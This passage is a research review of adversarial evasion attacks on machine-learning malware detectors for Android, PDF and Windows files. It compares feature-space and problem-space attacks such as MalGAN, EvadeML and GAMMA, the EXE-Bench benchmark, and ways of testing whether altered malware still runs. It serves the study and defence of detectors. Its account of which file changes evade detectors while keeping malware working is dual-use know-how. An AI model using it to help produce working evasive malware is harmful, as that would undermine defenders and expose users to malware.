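Dyrmishi and colleagues define an unconstrained attack as one in which the attacker may change any feature as long as the vector stays close to the original. They checked the resulting vectors against some basic rules for Windows files. One rule is that a vector can't mark more imported functions as present than its own total for imports allows. None of the vectors from the PGD attack satisfied the rules. With its own rules switched off, the MoEvA2 attack satisfied them in 2% of cases.

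With the rules switched on, all of MoEvA2's vectors passed, as expected, because the attack searches for vectors that obey such rules. A vector must pass to be realisable, but passing doesn't guarantee that it is, because the rules cover only some of the dependencies between features.

In *Rapid degradation of linear Android Malware detection under white-box feature-space perturbations*, Irawan and Atmajaya (2026) tested two linear detectors, and a simple combination of the two, on about 100,000 Android apps. The PGD attack could make only small changes, at most 0.10 per feature. F1 fell by 68 to 84%, mostly because the detectors missed far more malware.

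A limit of 0.10 sounds strict, but it applies to each feature separately and places no cap on how many features change. If a linear detector gives feature i the weight w_i, the attack can lower the score by as much as

0.10 × Σ |w_i|, over all features i

If a detector has 10,000 features whose weights average 0.02 in absolute value, the absolute weights sum to 200. An attack that changes every feature by 0.1 can then lower the score by 20, although each change lowers it by only 0.002 on average. The reduction is smaller if feature values must stay between 0 and 1, because the value of an absent feature can only increase and that of a present feature can only decrease.

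Whether any app could have such a vector depends on the features. The abstract describes them as static but doesn't specify whether they are yes/no. If they are, as in DREBIN, no app can have a value of 0.1, since an app either requests a permission or does not. Rounding every value to the nearest whole number would then restore the original vector and undo the attack. If the features are counts or sizes scaled to between 0 and 1, editing a real program might well change one of them by 0.1. But the attack changes nearly all of them at once, each in whichever direction lowers the score.

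In both cases the experiment measures how sensitive the classifier is to small changes spread over many inputs, which is useful for comparing classifiers. Irawan and Atmajaya found that training with the Huber loss, which is less affected by outliers, gave an F1 4 to 9% higher than the alternative at moderate budgets. The experiment gives no evidence that any app evades detection.

In their experiments, PGD consistently did more damage than FGSM, an attack that takes a single step of the full permitted size. This is odd because the gradient of a linear score points the same way everywhere, so when the only limit is on each feature's change, one full step already reaches the lowest possible score. PGD's advantage must come from something else, perhaps the combined model or the settings of the two attacks.

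### Rules that allow only additions

*Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (Grosse, Papernot and colleagues, 2016) adapts an attack on images to yes/no features. It limits the number of changes rather than the size of each change, because every change to a yes/no feature has size 1. The authors set the limit at 20 because the average malicious app in the DREBIN data has 62 features and a quarter have more than 83, so an average app with 20 additions still has an ordinary number of features.

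The attack could also only add features from the manifest, never remove any. At each step, it uses the gradient to find the absent manifest feature that would do most to make the app look benign, and sets it to 1. It stops when the network classifies the app as benign, when no addition helps, or when it reaches the limit of 20 additions. Across 35 trained neural networks, the attack succeeded on between 35% and 84% of the malware that each network had originally detected, and on more than 50% for all but three networks.

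These rules make the vectors far more plausible than those PGD produces, because every value is 0 or 1 and the app keeps all its original features. Grosse and colleagues argue that an extra line in the manifest doesn't interfere with what the app does, but they didn't run altered apps to test this. A defender could still discard the unused permissions.

One of their comparisons is informative even though it involved no modified apps. They retrained the detector on manifest features alone, which left about 234,000 of the original 545,000 features, all of which the attacker could change. The attack success rate rose from about 62% to as much as 99%. This shows developers choosing features that a detector becomes easier to fool when they discard the features that are hard for an attacker to change.

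Hu and Tan (2017), in *Generating Adversarial Malware Examples for Black-Box Attacks Based on GAN*, kept the add-only rule but dropped the limit on the number of changes and the need to know the model. Their attack, MalGAN, trains two neural networks. The substitute detector learns to reproduce the outputs of the real detector, which the attacker can query but not inspect. The generator takes a malware vector and random numbers, and selects features to add so that the substitute classifies the vector as benign. Each vector had 160 yes/no features, each showing whether the program calls a particular system function.

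Hu and Tan tested MalGAN against six kinds of classifier. When the attacker and the detector had the same training data, detection of test malware fell from at least 92% to at most 0.19%. With separate training data, the highest detection rate after the attack was 2.11%, for a decision tree.

The MalGAN paper contrasts its results with the 40 to 84% success rates it cites for Grosse and colleagues. The comparison isn't fair, because Grosse and colleagues allowed at most 20 changes out of hundreds of thousands of features, while MalGAN's training objective doesn't limit how many of the 160 features it adds. Without a limit, some of the six detectors can be evaded without a neural network. For example, logistic regression is a linear model, so adding every absent feature with a negative weight would work at least as well as MalGAN.

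MalGAN's results show that an attacker can imitate a detector closely enough to find its weak points in feature space. But MalGAN outputs a list of functions that the program should appear to call. Hu and Tan built no programs with those calls, so nobody knows how many of the evasions would have survived the side effects of adding them.

### Rules learned from real apps

An add-only rule doesn't express which features go together. Experts can write rules that do for a few features, but not for thousands. *Level Up with ML Vulnerability Identification*, by Bostani, Zhao, Liu and Moonsamy, presents a method for learning these rules from the feature vectors of about 122,000 Android apps. Bostani reprints it in *Rethinking the Security of Machine Learning in Malware Detection* (2025).

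The method first computes the correlation between every pair of features. For yes/no features, the correlation is 1 only if the two occur in exactly the same apps. The method then requires such features to always appear together.

For weaker relationships, it sorts the features into groups. It picks one feature from each set with correlations above 0.9 as the seed of a group. Every other feature joins the seed to which it has the strongest chain of correlations, and a chain's strength is the lowest correlation in it. If a feature has a correlation of 0.5 with a seed, but 0.8 with a third feature that has a correlation of 0.6 with the seed, the chain through the third feature has strength 0.6 and is stronger than the direct link. A feature may appear in a vector only alongside at least one other member of its group.

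An attack under these rules that adds a feature must also add all of the feature's perfect partners and one member of its group, and these additions count towards the budget.

Bostani tested whether the rules reflect real apps by measuring what share of the features added by an attack obey them. Each attack could add up to 30 features against a neural network that used DREBIN features. The rules held for 73.8% of the features added by Pierazzi and colleagues' attack, which inserts code from other apps, compared with 44.6% for PGD. This suggests that the rules partly reflect how features occur in working code.

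The other 26.2% of the features that came with real code broke the rules, so the rules wrongly forbid some changes that a program can make. Ordinary apps break them too. When Bostani used the rules as a filter, flagging any app in which fewer than 92% of the features obeyed them, the filter caught 75.4% of the vectors from Grosse and colleagues' attack but also flagged 6.9% of ordinary apps.

In other respects the rules are too loose. In DREBIN, every permission an app uses is also one it requests, but many apps request permissions they never use. The used and requested features for a permission therefore don't occur in exactly the same apps, so their correlation is below 1 and the strict rule doesn't apply. A vector could then contain the used permission without the requested one, provided another member of the group was present. Bostani expects more training apps to improve the rules. They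 would remove some chance correlations but wouldn't fix this problem, because a one-way requirement appears in the correlations only as a weak relationship.

The learned rules exclude some vectors of valid programs and admit some that no program can have. Neither of Pierazzi and colleagues' theorems applies to the set of vectors that the rules allow. An attack that obeys the rules imitates a real attack better than PGD does, and Bostani uses it mainly to train detectors. Confirming that a real program can have a given evasive vector still requires building one.

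### Comparing defences on vectors alone

Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, used only feature vectors to test eight Android detectors, seven of which had some defence against evasion. They give controlled evaluation and practical relevance as their reasons. The first reason is sound, because every detector faced the same attack on the same 10,000 yes/no DREBIN features. Practical relevance depends on whether apps with the altered vectors exist.

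Jafari and Shameli-Sendi's main concern is that earlier tests used weak attacks. Gradient attacks produce fractions, which have to be rounded to 0 or 1 to give a valid feature vector. The Carlini-Wagner attack, for example, looks for the smallest overall change and tends to spread it over many features, so simple rounding erases most of these small changes. They instead sort the changes by size and apply them in full, one at a time, until the detector classifies the sample as benign. Against the defence from *PAD*, the success rate of the Carlini-Wagner attack was 8.25% with the better of two standard rounding methods and 36.82% with the new one. Against an undefended neural network, it rose from 49.45% to 100%.

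They also designed an attack of their own, σ-binary, that tries to change as few features as possible. The number of changed features jumps from one whole number to the next, so it has no useful gradient. σ-binary replaces it with a smooth approximation:

Σ δ_i² / (δ_i² + σ), over all features i

Here δ_i is the change to feature i and σ is a small positive number. Each term is 0 for an unchanged feature and close to 1 for a feature that has changed by much more than √σ, so the sum is roughly the number of changed features.

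The table gives σ-binary's attack success rate against four of the detectors, as a share of the malicious test vectors. The attacker has complete knowledge of each detector. The last column shows how many benign apps each detector flags when there is no attack. AT-rFGSM and AT-MaxMA are neural networks trained on adversarial vectors to resist attacks, and PAD-SMA adds a second model to detect signs of an attack.

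| Detector | Up to 10 changes | Up to 50 changes | No limit | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 94.75% | 100% | 100% | 3.13% |
| AT-rFGSM | 51.35% | 92.01% | 99.45% | 6.45% |
| AT-MaxMA | 23.32% | 65.17% | 96.62% | 9.61% |
| PAD-SMA | 36.34% | 89.79% | 94.56% | 10.43% |

In earlier tests, 15 gradient attacks with no limit on changes had success rates below 16.55% against PAD-SMA. σ-binary reached 94.56%, so the earlier attacks had failed to find evasive vectors that existed.

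The ranking of the defences also depends on how many changes the attacker can make. AT-MaxMA is the most robust at 10 and 50 changes, but PAD-SMA is slightly ahead when there is no limit. Both flag about three times as many benign apps as the undefended network. Part of their advantage may come from labelling apps as malicious more often in general, and a comparison at equal false positive rates would show how much.

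Jafari and Shameli-Sendi state that attacks on vectors preserve the functionality of the original malware. A vector has no functionality, so the statement can only refer to an app that would produce the vector. They cite an "approximate inverse mapping" from earlier work, which is supposed to translate changes to the vector into changes to the app. But they built no apps and calculated their success rates from vectors.

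The formal constraints don't guarantee functionality either. They set a lower and an upper limit for each feature separately, which can stop the attack from removing a permission but can't express the requirement that an app must request every permission it uses. Preserved functionality is therefore an assumption. The preliminary experiments in *PAD*, where side effects weakened attacks only slightly, make this assumption more plausible for features like these, but they didn't test σ-binary's vectors.

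Some of the conclusions hold without the assumption. A median of four feature changes was enough to change the undefended network's classification, so its classifications often depend on a few features. A developer can discover this with little effort and fix it, or reject the detector, before anyone spends weeks altering real apps.

A good result when the attack can make only a few changes is much less informative. AT-MaxMA resisted the attack on about 77% of the malware when the limit was 10 changes, but on only 3% when there was no limit. Changes to real programs can easily alter more than 10 features. In Bostani's experiments, Pierazzi and colleagues' attack had to add an average of 30 features to evade an undefended neural network on DREBIN features, so a test that stops at 10 would leave out many of the programs that evade the network.

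## Experiments that produce runnable files

When a researcher alters a program and then extracts its features, the vector belongs to a real file. This doesn't establish that the file still does harm, or that the researcher tried the changes an attacker would try. The available changes depend on the file type. A PDF often survives deletions and replacements, but researchers who alter compiled programs mostly add content, because few other changes are sure to leave the program working.

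### PDF files: random changes guided by a score

In *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, Xu, Qi and Evans assumed a black-box attacker who can submit files to a detector and see each score.

The EvadeML system represents a PDF as a tree of objects, such as pages, fonts and scripts. It changes the tree at random by deleting objects, replacing them or inserting objects from benign PDFs. It then opens each variant in an isolated virtual machine to check that the malware still makes its original network requests. It keeps randomly changing the most promising variants that pass this check until one evades the detector. It also reuses changes that worked on one file to speed up the search on later files.

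The team ran local copies of two detectors. The copy of PDFrate had 135 features, such as the number of objects and their positions in the file. Hidost had 6,087 yes/no features, each recording whether a particular path through the tree exists. Hidost's designers had intended it to be hard to evade and had tested it with an attack that could only add features to the vectors. The attack raised the number of missed files from 28 to 30 out of 5,000.

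EvadeML evaded both detectors with all 500 starting files.

| | Search against PDFrate | Search against Hidost |
|---|---|---|
| Starting files with an evasive variant | 500 of 500 | 500 of 500 |
| Evasive variants found | 16,985 | 2,859 |
| Average time per starting file | 16 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Starting files whose variants also evaded the other detector | 2 | 388 |

Of the 2,859 variants that evaded Hidost, 761 had only gained features. So the designers' own attack had found almost no evasions because its search was too weak, not because it could only add features.

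A single kind of change to a file can affect much of its feature vector. In one case, inserting benign pages altered 25 of PDFrate's features and lowered the score from 0.998 to 0.43, below the threshold of 0.5. The file grew from about 36,000 bytes to 504,000. The most influential feature was the number of fonts. Most malware in the training data contained no fonts, so PDFrate had learned to associate fonts with benign files. A feature-vector study that allowed at most ten feature changes would have excluded this variant, even though adding pages is among the simplest ways to change a PDF.

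### Android apps: code from benign apps

EvadeML makes changes without knowing which will help, then checks the score. Pierazzi and colleagues assumed a white-box attacker, who can work out in advance which changes should help. They attacked DREBIN, which uses a linear support vector machine (SVM), and Sec-SVM, a hardened version of it.

They used about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, roughly a tenth of them malicious, and trained the detectors on a random two-thirds. The remaining third included 5,952 malicious apps, of which DREBIN detected 5,330 and Sec-SVM 4,108. They attacked each detector using only the malicious apps it had detected.

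The attack adds pieces of code from benign apps, placed so that they never run. Each piece contains a feature that the detector associates with benign apps, along with the other features that its code needs. The researchers estimated these extra features beforehand by inserting each piece into a nearly empty app and extracting the features. The attack can then search over vectors, which takes almost no time. It builds the app only after it has chosen enough pieces, then extracts the features again to confirm the result. Inserting the code took less than 100 seconds for most apps and never more than about 33 minutes.

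Pierazzi and colleagues ran the attack at two strengths. The low-confidence version stops just past the detector's threshold, and the high-confidence version continues until the score is well within the range of benign apps. The modified apps evaded the detector 100% of the time, not counting the cases where the software that inserts the code failed with an error.

| Detector | Attack | Apps built without a tool error | Evasion among those apps |
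|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | Low confidence | 89.5% | 100% |
| DREBIN | High confidence | 85.0% | 100% |
| Sec-SVM | Low confidence | 80.4% | 100% |
| Sec-SVM | High confidence | 73.3% | 100% |

The error rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.7%. Pierazzi and colleagues attribute the errors to bugs in a research prototype, and an attacker with better software would presumably have fewer.

### Why counting features overstated Sec-SVM's strength

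Sec-SVM limits the size of every weight during training, so no single feature can change the score much. If the largest weight allowed is k, an attacker has to change more than f / k features to bring a score of f below zero.

Suppose a malicious app scores 1.9. To evade an ordinary linear detector, the attacker might need to add only three features, with weights of −0.9, −0.7 and −0.5, which add up to −2.1. If no weight can exceed 0.25 in size, the attacker needs at least eight. Sec-SVM's designers measured its robustness by the number of changed features, and by that measure it is much stronger than DREBIN. Pierazzi and colleagues report that evading Sec-SVM took more than 50 changes on average.

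An attacker who inserts code can add several features at once. If one piece of benign code contains ten features with weights of −0.2 each, inserting it lowers the score by 2.0, and the app evades detection.

The experiment supports this explanation. Evading Sec-SVM took more feature changes than evading DREBIN, but Pierazzi and colleagues found little difference between the two groups of finished apps on general statistics that might give an altered app away. Most of the apps also stayed within the normal range for benign apps. The feature count therefore made evading Sec-SVM seem harder than it was.

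The count is still a fair estimate of effort when each feature needs its own change. Grosse and colleagues' attack, for example, added manifest entries one at a time and stopped at 20, which would usually be too few against Sec-SVM. Sec-SVM was also somewhat harder for the code-inserting attack, with tool errors 9 to 12 percentage points more common than against DREBIN.

Sec-SVM also detected fewer of the malicious test apps before any attack, 69% compared with DREBIN's 90%. Minor training problems in the researchers' version of Sec-SVM may explain part of this gap.

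### Windows programs: each detector has its own weak spot

Many of the early Windows experiments targeted neural networks that read raw bytes. A Windows executable contains regions that the operating system ignores, and a researcher can alter or enlarge these without changing the program's instructions. In *Adversarial EXEmples*, Demetrio, Coull and colleagues (2020) tested several such changes on 104 malicious files they collected in late 2018. Their targets were MalConv, EMBER's decision trees and a deeper network that reads only the first 100 kilobytes of a file. They set each detector's threshold to give a false positive rate of 0.1%.

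Adding bytes at the end of a file worked against MalConv but had little effect on the deeper network, which takes only the first 100 kilobytes of a file as input. White-box attacks that displaced content near the start of the file were much more effective against the deeper network, and they altered only about 2% of its input. Training that network on 16.3 million files instead of EMBER's 1.1 million made it less robust to white-box attacks but more robust to query-based attacks.

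Demetrio and colleagues also tested an older attack that optimises the numbers representing the bytes and converts them back to real bytes only at the end. The attack had little effect on the deeper network, and they attribute this partly to the inverse feature-mapping problem.

None of the new changes got a file past the decision trees. Files built to evade the neural networks failed against the trees, and so did attacks that queried the trees directly up to 3,000 times per file. Most of the trees' features describe things these changes barely affect, such as imported functions and section properties.

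The trees were still easy to evade with a different kind of change. *Functionality-preserving Black-box Optimization of Adversarial Windows Malware* (2020), by Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues, introduced GAMMA, an attack that adds content copied from benign programs. The attacker sees only the detector's scores and searches for additions that lower them, with an adjustable penalty on the amount of added content. The table shows detection rates for 500 malicious files attacked with a very small penalty. The rates before the attack are for the 15,000 malicious files that the 500 were drawn from.

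| Detector | Before the attack | Content added at the end | Content added as new sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER's decision trees | 95% | 28% | 14% |
| MalConv | 69% | 6% | 4% |

The thresholds gave false positive rates of 3.9% for the trees and 3.5% for MalConv, which are high enough to favour the defender. The attack added roughly a megabyte per file. With a heavy penalty on size, it added about 300 to 360 kilobytes, and the trees then detected just over half of the files. Random bytes had little effect, so the benign content mattered. An attacker who saw only the verdict, not the score, did almost as well.

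When Demetrio and colleagues used GAMMA to append benign content to the end of files, it failed against the deeper network, again because the network's input is short. Testing only changes near the start of the file would have made the trees look far more robust than the network, and testing only content added at the end would have reversed that ranking.

Even GAMMA covers only a small part of what an attacker might do. Ling and colleagues note that it makes just two kinds of change, and they describe other Windows attacks that rewrite a program's instructions or pack it inside another program.

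### EXE-Bench: thirty detectors under the same attacks

Results are hard to compare across studies because each study uses different files, thresholds and attacks. In *EXE-Bench*, Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) therefore trained 30 static Windows detectors on the same set of about 750,000 files from the original EMBER collection. They gave each detector four scores from 0 to 1, for F1 on ordinary test files, F1 on files from 2019 to 2022, robustness to attack, and speed, and then averaged them.

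For the robustness measure, they altered 5,000 malicious files from the EMBER test set. The attacks overwrote unused header bytes, inserted content before the first section or added content from benign programs, with at most 500 queries per file. The size of a change is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of bytes that one must insert, delete or replace to turn the original file into the altered one. DR(ε) is the share of altered files at budget ε that the detector still flags. The robustness score R is the average of this detection rate over all budgets up to the largest change in the benchmark, ε_max:

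R = (1 / ε_max) · ∫ DR(ε) dε, from 0 to ε_max

The table shows eight of the 30 detectors. BBDnn has the same basic design as the deeper network in the 2020 experiments. NGramConv is a small network that reads the first 500 kilobytes, and ResNet18 treats the file as a picture. The "fixed chunks" versions split a file into pieces, classify each piece and take a majority vote.

| Detector | Overall | Test files | Later files | Robustness | Speed |
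|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER's decision trees | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| BBDnn | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| BBDnn, fixed chunks | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| MalConv | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| NGramConv, fixed chunks | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.15 | 0.96 |
| NGramConv | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.92 |
| MalConv, fixed chunks | 0.62 | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.99 |
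| ResNet18 | 0.61 | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.95 |

EMBER's 2018 decision trees came first on every measure except speed. Ponte and colleagues conclude that features designed by experts are still useful. MalConv did about as well as the trees on ordinary test files but far worse under attack, so accuracy on unaltered files predicts robustness poorly.

The benchmark included 24 "certifiable" detectors, which classify a file by majority vote over pieces or noisy copies of it. Earlier work had presented such designs as robust because they come with guarantees against limited changes. For both BBDnn and MalConv, all six voting versions scored lower on robustness than the plain network. Most voting versions of the other two networks scored higher than the plain ones, but none scored above 0.19.

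These results are worse than they look, because the test was easier for the voting detectors. Ponte and colleagues tested them only with files optimised against other detectors, since attacking them directly would have taken too much computing power. The researchers suggest that the voting may be the problem. When an attacker adds a lot of benign content, many of the pieces contain mostly benign bytes and are therefore counted as benign votes.

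The low scores don't contradict the guarantees, since some of these attacks added megabytes to the files. Ponte and colleagues also had to shorten the inputs to some of these detectors, and they didn't compute the certified limits because that would have taken too much computation.

A model can have a high robustness score and still be vulnerable to small changes, because R gives equal weight to every byte of distance. If the largest change were 5 million bytes, detection rates for changes of up to 5,000 bytes would make up only a thousandth of the score. R therefore mainly measures resistance to very large additions. Ponte and colleagues acknowledge that this gives BBDnn an advantage, because it ignores most of the added content. The small changes near the start of the file that defeated this design in 2020 would hardly affect its R.

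R is also an average that includes files the researchers had optimised against other detectors, whereas a real attacker would use whichever change worked best. This difference helps explain why the trees scored 0.80 in EXE-Bench when GAMMA had cut their detection rate to 14%, though the two experiments also used different malware and different benign content.

R does not count false alarms, so a detector that flagged every file would score a perfect 1. Ponte and colleagues guarded against this by setting the ordinary detectors to a false positive rate of 1%, but they could not do the same for the voting detectors without interfering with the certificates.

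### What a success or a failure establishes

An altered file that still works and evades a detector shows that evasion is possible for that detector and that starting file, with the changes the study permitted.

How far the result extends to other malware depends on how the researchers chose their files. EvadeML's 500 files came from an archive of 10,980. The researchers excluded most of the others because the virtual machine recorded no network activity from them. The files that remained exploited only two vulnerabilities in Adobe's PDF reader, one catalogued in 2007 and the other in 2009. Xu, Qi and Evans argue that this selection shouldn't affect the success rate, because attackers can build a test environment to suit their own malware. Their argument is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it on other kinds of PDF malware.

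The selection also showed that Hidost missed nearly two-thirds of the working malware before EvadeML's search began. It detected only 502 of the 1,384 distinct files that still worked after the software had parsed and rewritten them.

As with feature vectors, a failed search doesn't prove that a detector is robust. In some cases, though, no evasive variant exists, such as when the detector flags every file. *Phantomware* (2026), a paper on generating malware variants to train detectors, uses such cases to prove that no algorithm can guarantee an evasive variant for every detector and malware sample.

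The search method can matter more than what the attacker knows. In Demetrio and colleagues' experiments, a white-box attack that shifted content within the file did poorly against MalConv because the gradient was mostly zero at the positions it could change. A black-box attack that made the same kind of change by trial and error lowered MalConv's detection rate. The length of the search also matters. EvadeML needed four rounds of searching to evade PDFrate with all 500 files, and stopping after the first round would have made PDFrate look more robust than it was.

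Many of these experiments are small because they take a lot of computing time. Generators that repeatedly alter a file and classify the result do not scale easily, according to *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*. Pierazzi and colleagues needed about a month to run all their configurations, so they randomly split their apps into training and test sets only once.

Larger experiments can still use old or unrepresentative files. Ponte and colleagues attacked 5,000 files from 2017 or earlier and excluded packed programs, whose contents are compressed or encrypted, although packing is common in malware. In the 2020 study, 46 of the 104 files were packed. EXE-Bench also leaves out detectors that use Transformers and detectors hardened on altered files, because training either kind required too many resources.

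Nearly all of these experiments test one model at a time. *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (2026) notes that few academic studies examine systems that combine several models.

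## How studies check that a changed program still works

A file that evades a detector is useless to an attacker if the alteration broke it. A static detector doesn't run the file, so its score doesn't show whether the file still works, and researchers need another way to compare the altered program with the original.

No algorithm can tell, for every pair of programs, whether the two behave identically. If one could, it could also tell whether any program P finishes. It would compare two longer programs, one that runs P and then deletes a file, and one that runs P and then stops. These behave identically only if P never finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it finishes. Digregorio, Maccarrone and colleagues (2024), in *Tarallo*, give this limit as their reason for testing whether altered malware still works instead of proving it. A proof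 may still be possible for one program and one simple change, but researchers who alter malware mostly rely on tests, or on an informal argument that a change is safe.

### What each substitute shows

The table ranks the usual substitutes from weakest to strongest. Preservation by construction means arguing that a kind of change leaves a program's behaviour intact, without testing the finished file. The argument can cover behaviour that no test would trigger, but only if the software that makes the change has no bugs.

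| Substitute | What it shows | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| The file parses | The format is valid | A valid file can crash or do nothing |
| The program installs and starts | The operating system accepts it | The harmful part may run later, or not at all |
| A sandbox (an isolated machine that records behaviour) sees the same malicious signs | Some harmful behaviour survives | Other functions may have broken, or the malware may recognise the sandbox and hide |
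| Traces of the two programs match | The recorded behaviour survives | The runs leave some paths unexplored, and behaviour varies between runs |
| The change is safe by construction | Everything survives, if the reasoning and the software are right | The software has bugs, or the program breaks an assumption |

Some papers treat a valid file format as proof that the program still works. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) reports that 87 to 96% of altered Windows files passed structural checks. It also reports rates for "functionality preserved", but these are the structural pass rate multiplied by the attack success rate. For example, a 94.2% pass rate multiplied by a 28.7% success rate gives 27.0%. The "functionality preserved" rates therefore don't seem to be based on running any files.

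Running the file is a better check, but a run without errors is weak evidence that the program still works as intended. *Intra-Section Code Cave Injection for Adversarial Evasion Attacks on Windows PE Malware* (2024) used a debugger and a virtual machine, and acknowledges that these checks could only establish that the malware ran without errors.

Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026), in *DroidBreaker*, measured how much such tests miss. They reviewed ten earlier attacks on Android detectors and found that none compared full traces of the original and altered apps. They applied three tests to apps from some of these attacks and from their own, DroidBreaker. The first test checked that the app could be rebuilt and installed, and the second that it ran without fatal errors. For the third, they recorded calls to selected system functions while a program worked through the app's screens for four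 minutes. To pass, the altered app had to call each of these functions that the original had called. They used a real phone because some malware detects emulators.

| Attack | Rebuilds and installs | Runs without fatal errors | Calls match |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADE (Li and Li, 2020) | 100 of 100 | 20 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| AdvDroidZero (He and colleagues, 2023) | 66 of 100 | 42 of 50 | 28 of 50 |
| Pierazzi and colleagues, after one repair | 100 of 100 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
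| Pierazzi and colleagues, after two repairs | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
| DroidBreaker | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 |

ADE's own authors had published the ADE apps. All the apps installed, but only 16% of those tested further kept their recorded behaviour.

Pierazzi and colleagues' attack inserts code that never runs, so it should be harmless to the app, but the supporting software also added malformed code, and Android refused to run the result. It is unclear how far this applies to the original experiment, because the build depended heavily on which versions of the supporting software were installed. With the unrepaired attack code, Scano and colleagues could build only 4 of 100 apps in the attack on DREBIN, while Pierazzi and colleagues had built 85 to 90%. For the last test after both repairs, Scano and colleagues report 32 passes in their table but 38 in their text.

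The trace test can also fail apps that the attack did not damage. Two of DroidBreaker's four failures were apps that broke even when the researchers rebuilt them without changes. In the other two, the recording software could not reconstruct the full trace. The test compares only one run of each version, so ordinary variation between runs can also look like damage. Scano and colleagues were comparing their own attack with rival ones, but this variation affects every attack in the table and is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 28 against 46.

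### Malware that behaves differently each time

Two runs of the same malware can produce quite different records. Digregorio and colleagues list several causes, including network conditions, the timing of parallel tasks, deliberate randomness and periods when the malware is dormant.

Studies can get around this by looking only for a few characteristic actions. EvadeML, for instance, checked that altered PDFs still made their original network requests. MAB-Malware (2022), an attack on Windows detectors by Song and colleagues, compares behavioural signatures, which are patterns that a sandbox flags as typical of malware. Such signs may appear in every run even when the details vary. But if a program steals passwords and also contacts a server, a test that looks only for the contact will pass a version that no longer steals passwords.

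Digregorio and colleagues ran each program five times before the change and five times after. They required every call that appeared in all five runs of the original to appear in at least one run of the altered version. By this test, 89% of the altered programs kept their behaviour.

They call 89% a lower bound, because some failures may come from random variation. But the test can also miss real damage. Suppose the original always makes calls A and B, and makes call C in four runs out of five. The altered version passes if it makes A and B, even if it can no longer make C. It also passes if A and B appear in different runs. The true rate could therefore be above or below 89%.

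*PhantomCall* (2026), which describes an attack on Windows detectors, uses a stricter comparison that takes account of order. It runs the original twice and the altered file once, and measures the distance between two sequences of calls x and y as

dist(x, y) = Lev(x, y) / length of the longer sequence

where Lev is the Levenshtein distance, as in EXE-Bench but counted in calls instead of bytes. The distance is 0 for identical sequences and at most 1. The altered file passes if its distance from the original is below a threshold, which is the 99.5th percentile of the distances between two runs of the same unaltered program.

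Of 1,706 evasive files, 147 (8.6%) failed the check. In 64 cases, the altered file's sequence of calls differed too much from the original's, and in the other 83, the altered file made fewer than 20 calls. The share that passed ranged from 86% to 97%, depending on the detector and its threshold.

This test also has weaknesses. The researchers calculated each threshold from at most 300 programs, so the one or two most erratic programs practically determined it. A program that normally behaves the same way every time could lose much of its behaviour and still pass. Some of the 83 short runs may also be due to chance. The researchers had selected programs that made at least 20 calls in both runs of the original, but a third run of the original might sometimes have fallen short. Running the originals a third time would have shown how often this happens.

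The 20-call minimum also excluded much of the malware. In one configuration, all 559 files evaded the detector, but only 211 were eligible for the functional test. The originals of the other files made too few calls in the sandbox for a comparison, perhaps because they detected the sandbox or were waiting for an event that did not occur.

Even a perfect match between the original and changed programs covers only the behaviour that the runs trigger. Digregorio and colleagues stopped each run after 300 seconds. If malware waits a week before acting or needs a command from its operator, a run of that length will not show whether its main function still works.

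### Changes that were supposed to be safe

Many researchers avoid testing by choosing changes that, under the file format's rules, cannot affect what the program does. *Functionality-preserving Black-box Optimization of Adversarial Windows Malware*, which introduced GAMMA, distinguishes changes that exploit ambiguities in the format from changes that alter how the program runs but keep its intended function. Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024), in *How to Train your Antivirus*, similarly assume a set of changes that by definition produce only valid programs.

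Studies commonly alter programs without testing whether they still work. *Creating Valid Adversarial Examples of Malware* (Kozák, Jureček and colleagues, 2023) lists ten studies that altered executable files and classifies six of them, including the one that introduced GAMMA, as having no empirical check that the programs still worked.

In *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an agent, a program that learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. The agent could make up to ten changes to a malicious Windows file, and earned a reward when the file evaded the detector. The changes were designed to keep the file working, but when the researchers ran ten of the evasive files in a virtual machine, only eight worked properly.

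With only ten files, the true rate could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%, but the explanation matters more than the number. Some malware deliberately breaks the rules of the file format in ways that Windows tolerates. Software that follows those rules when altering a file may misread such malware and damage it. A change that is safe in principle can therefore still break the kind of program that researchers want to test.

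Kozák and colleagues later tested individual changes on 100 benign Windows programs. They chose benign programs because malware might detect the sandbox. They ran each program three times before the change and three times after, and compared behavioural signatures, system calls and the processes the program started. A changed program passed if at least two of these three features each showed at least 95% agreement with the original.

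The table shows how many of the 100 programs still worked after a single change. The tools come from four reinforcement-learning attacks. Gym-malware is Anderson and colleagues' software, and AMG is Kozák and colleagues' own. A dash means the tool did not offer the change.

| Change | gym-malware | Pesidious | MAB-Malware | AMG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add content at the end | 100 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
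| Rename a section | 89 | 89 | 99 | 100 |
| Remove the certificate | 22 | – | 90 | 91 |
| Add an imported function | 20 | 42 | – | 66 |
| Add a section | 4 | 85 | 75 | 98 |

Adding content at the end of a program was safe with all four tools. Adding a section preserved function in 4 to 98 of the programs, depending on the tool, although all four nominally made the same change. Saying that "adding a section preserves function" is therefore incomplete without naming the tool.

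These rates probably overstate how well the changes work on malware, since ordinary programs are less likely to contain deliberate violations of the format's rules. The test may also be more lenient than described. Kozák and colleagues' pseudocode adds up matches across the three runs, so a program could pass by matching on one feature twice.

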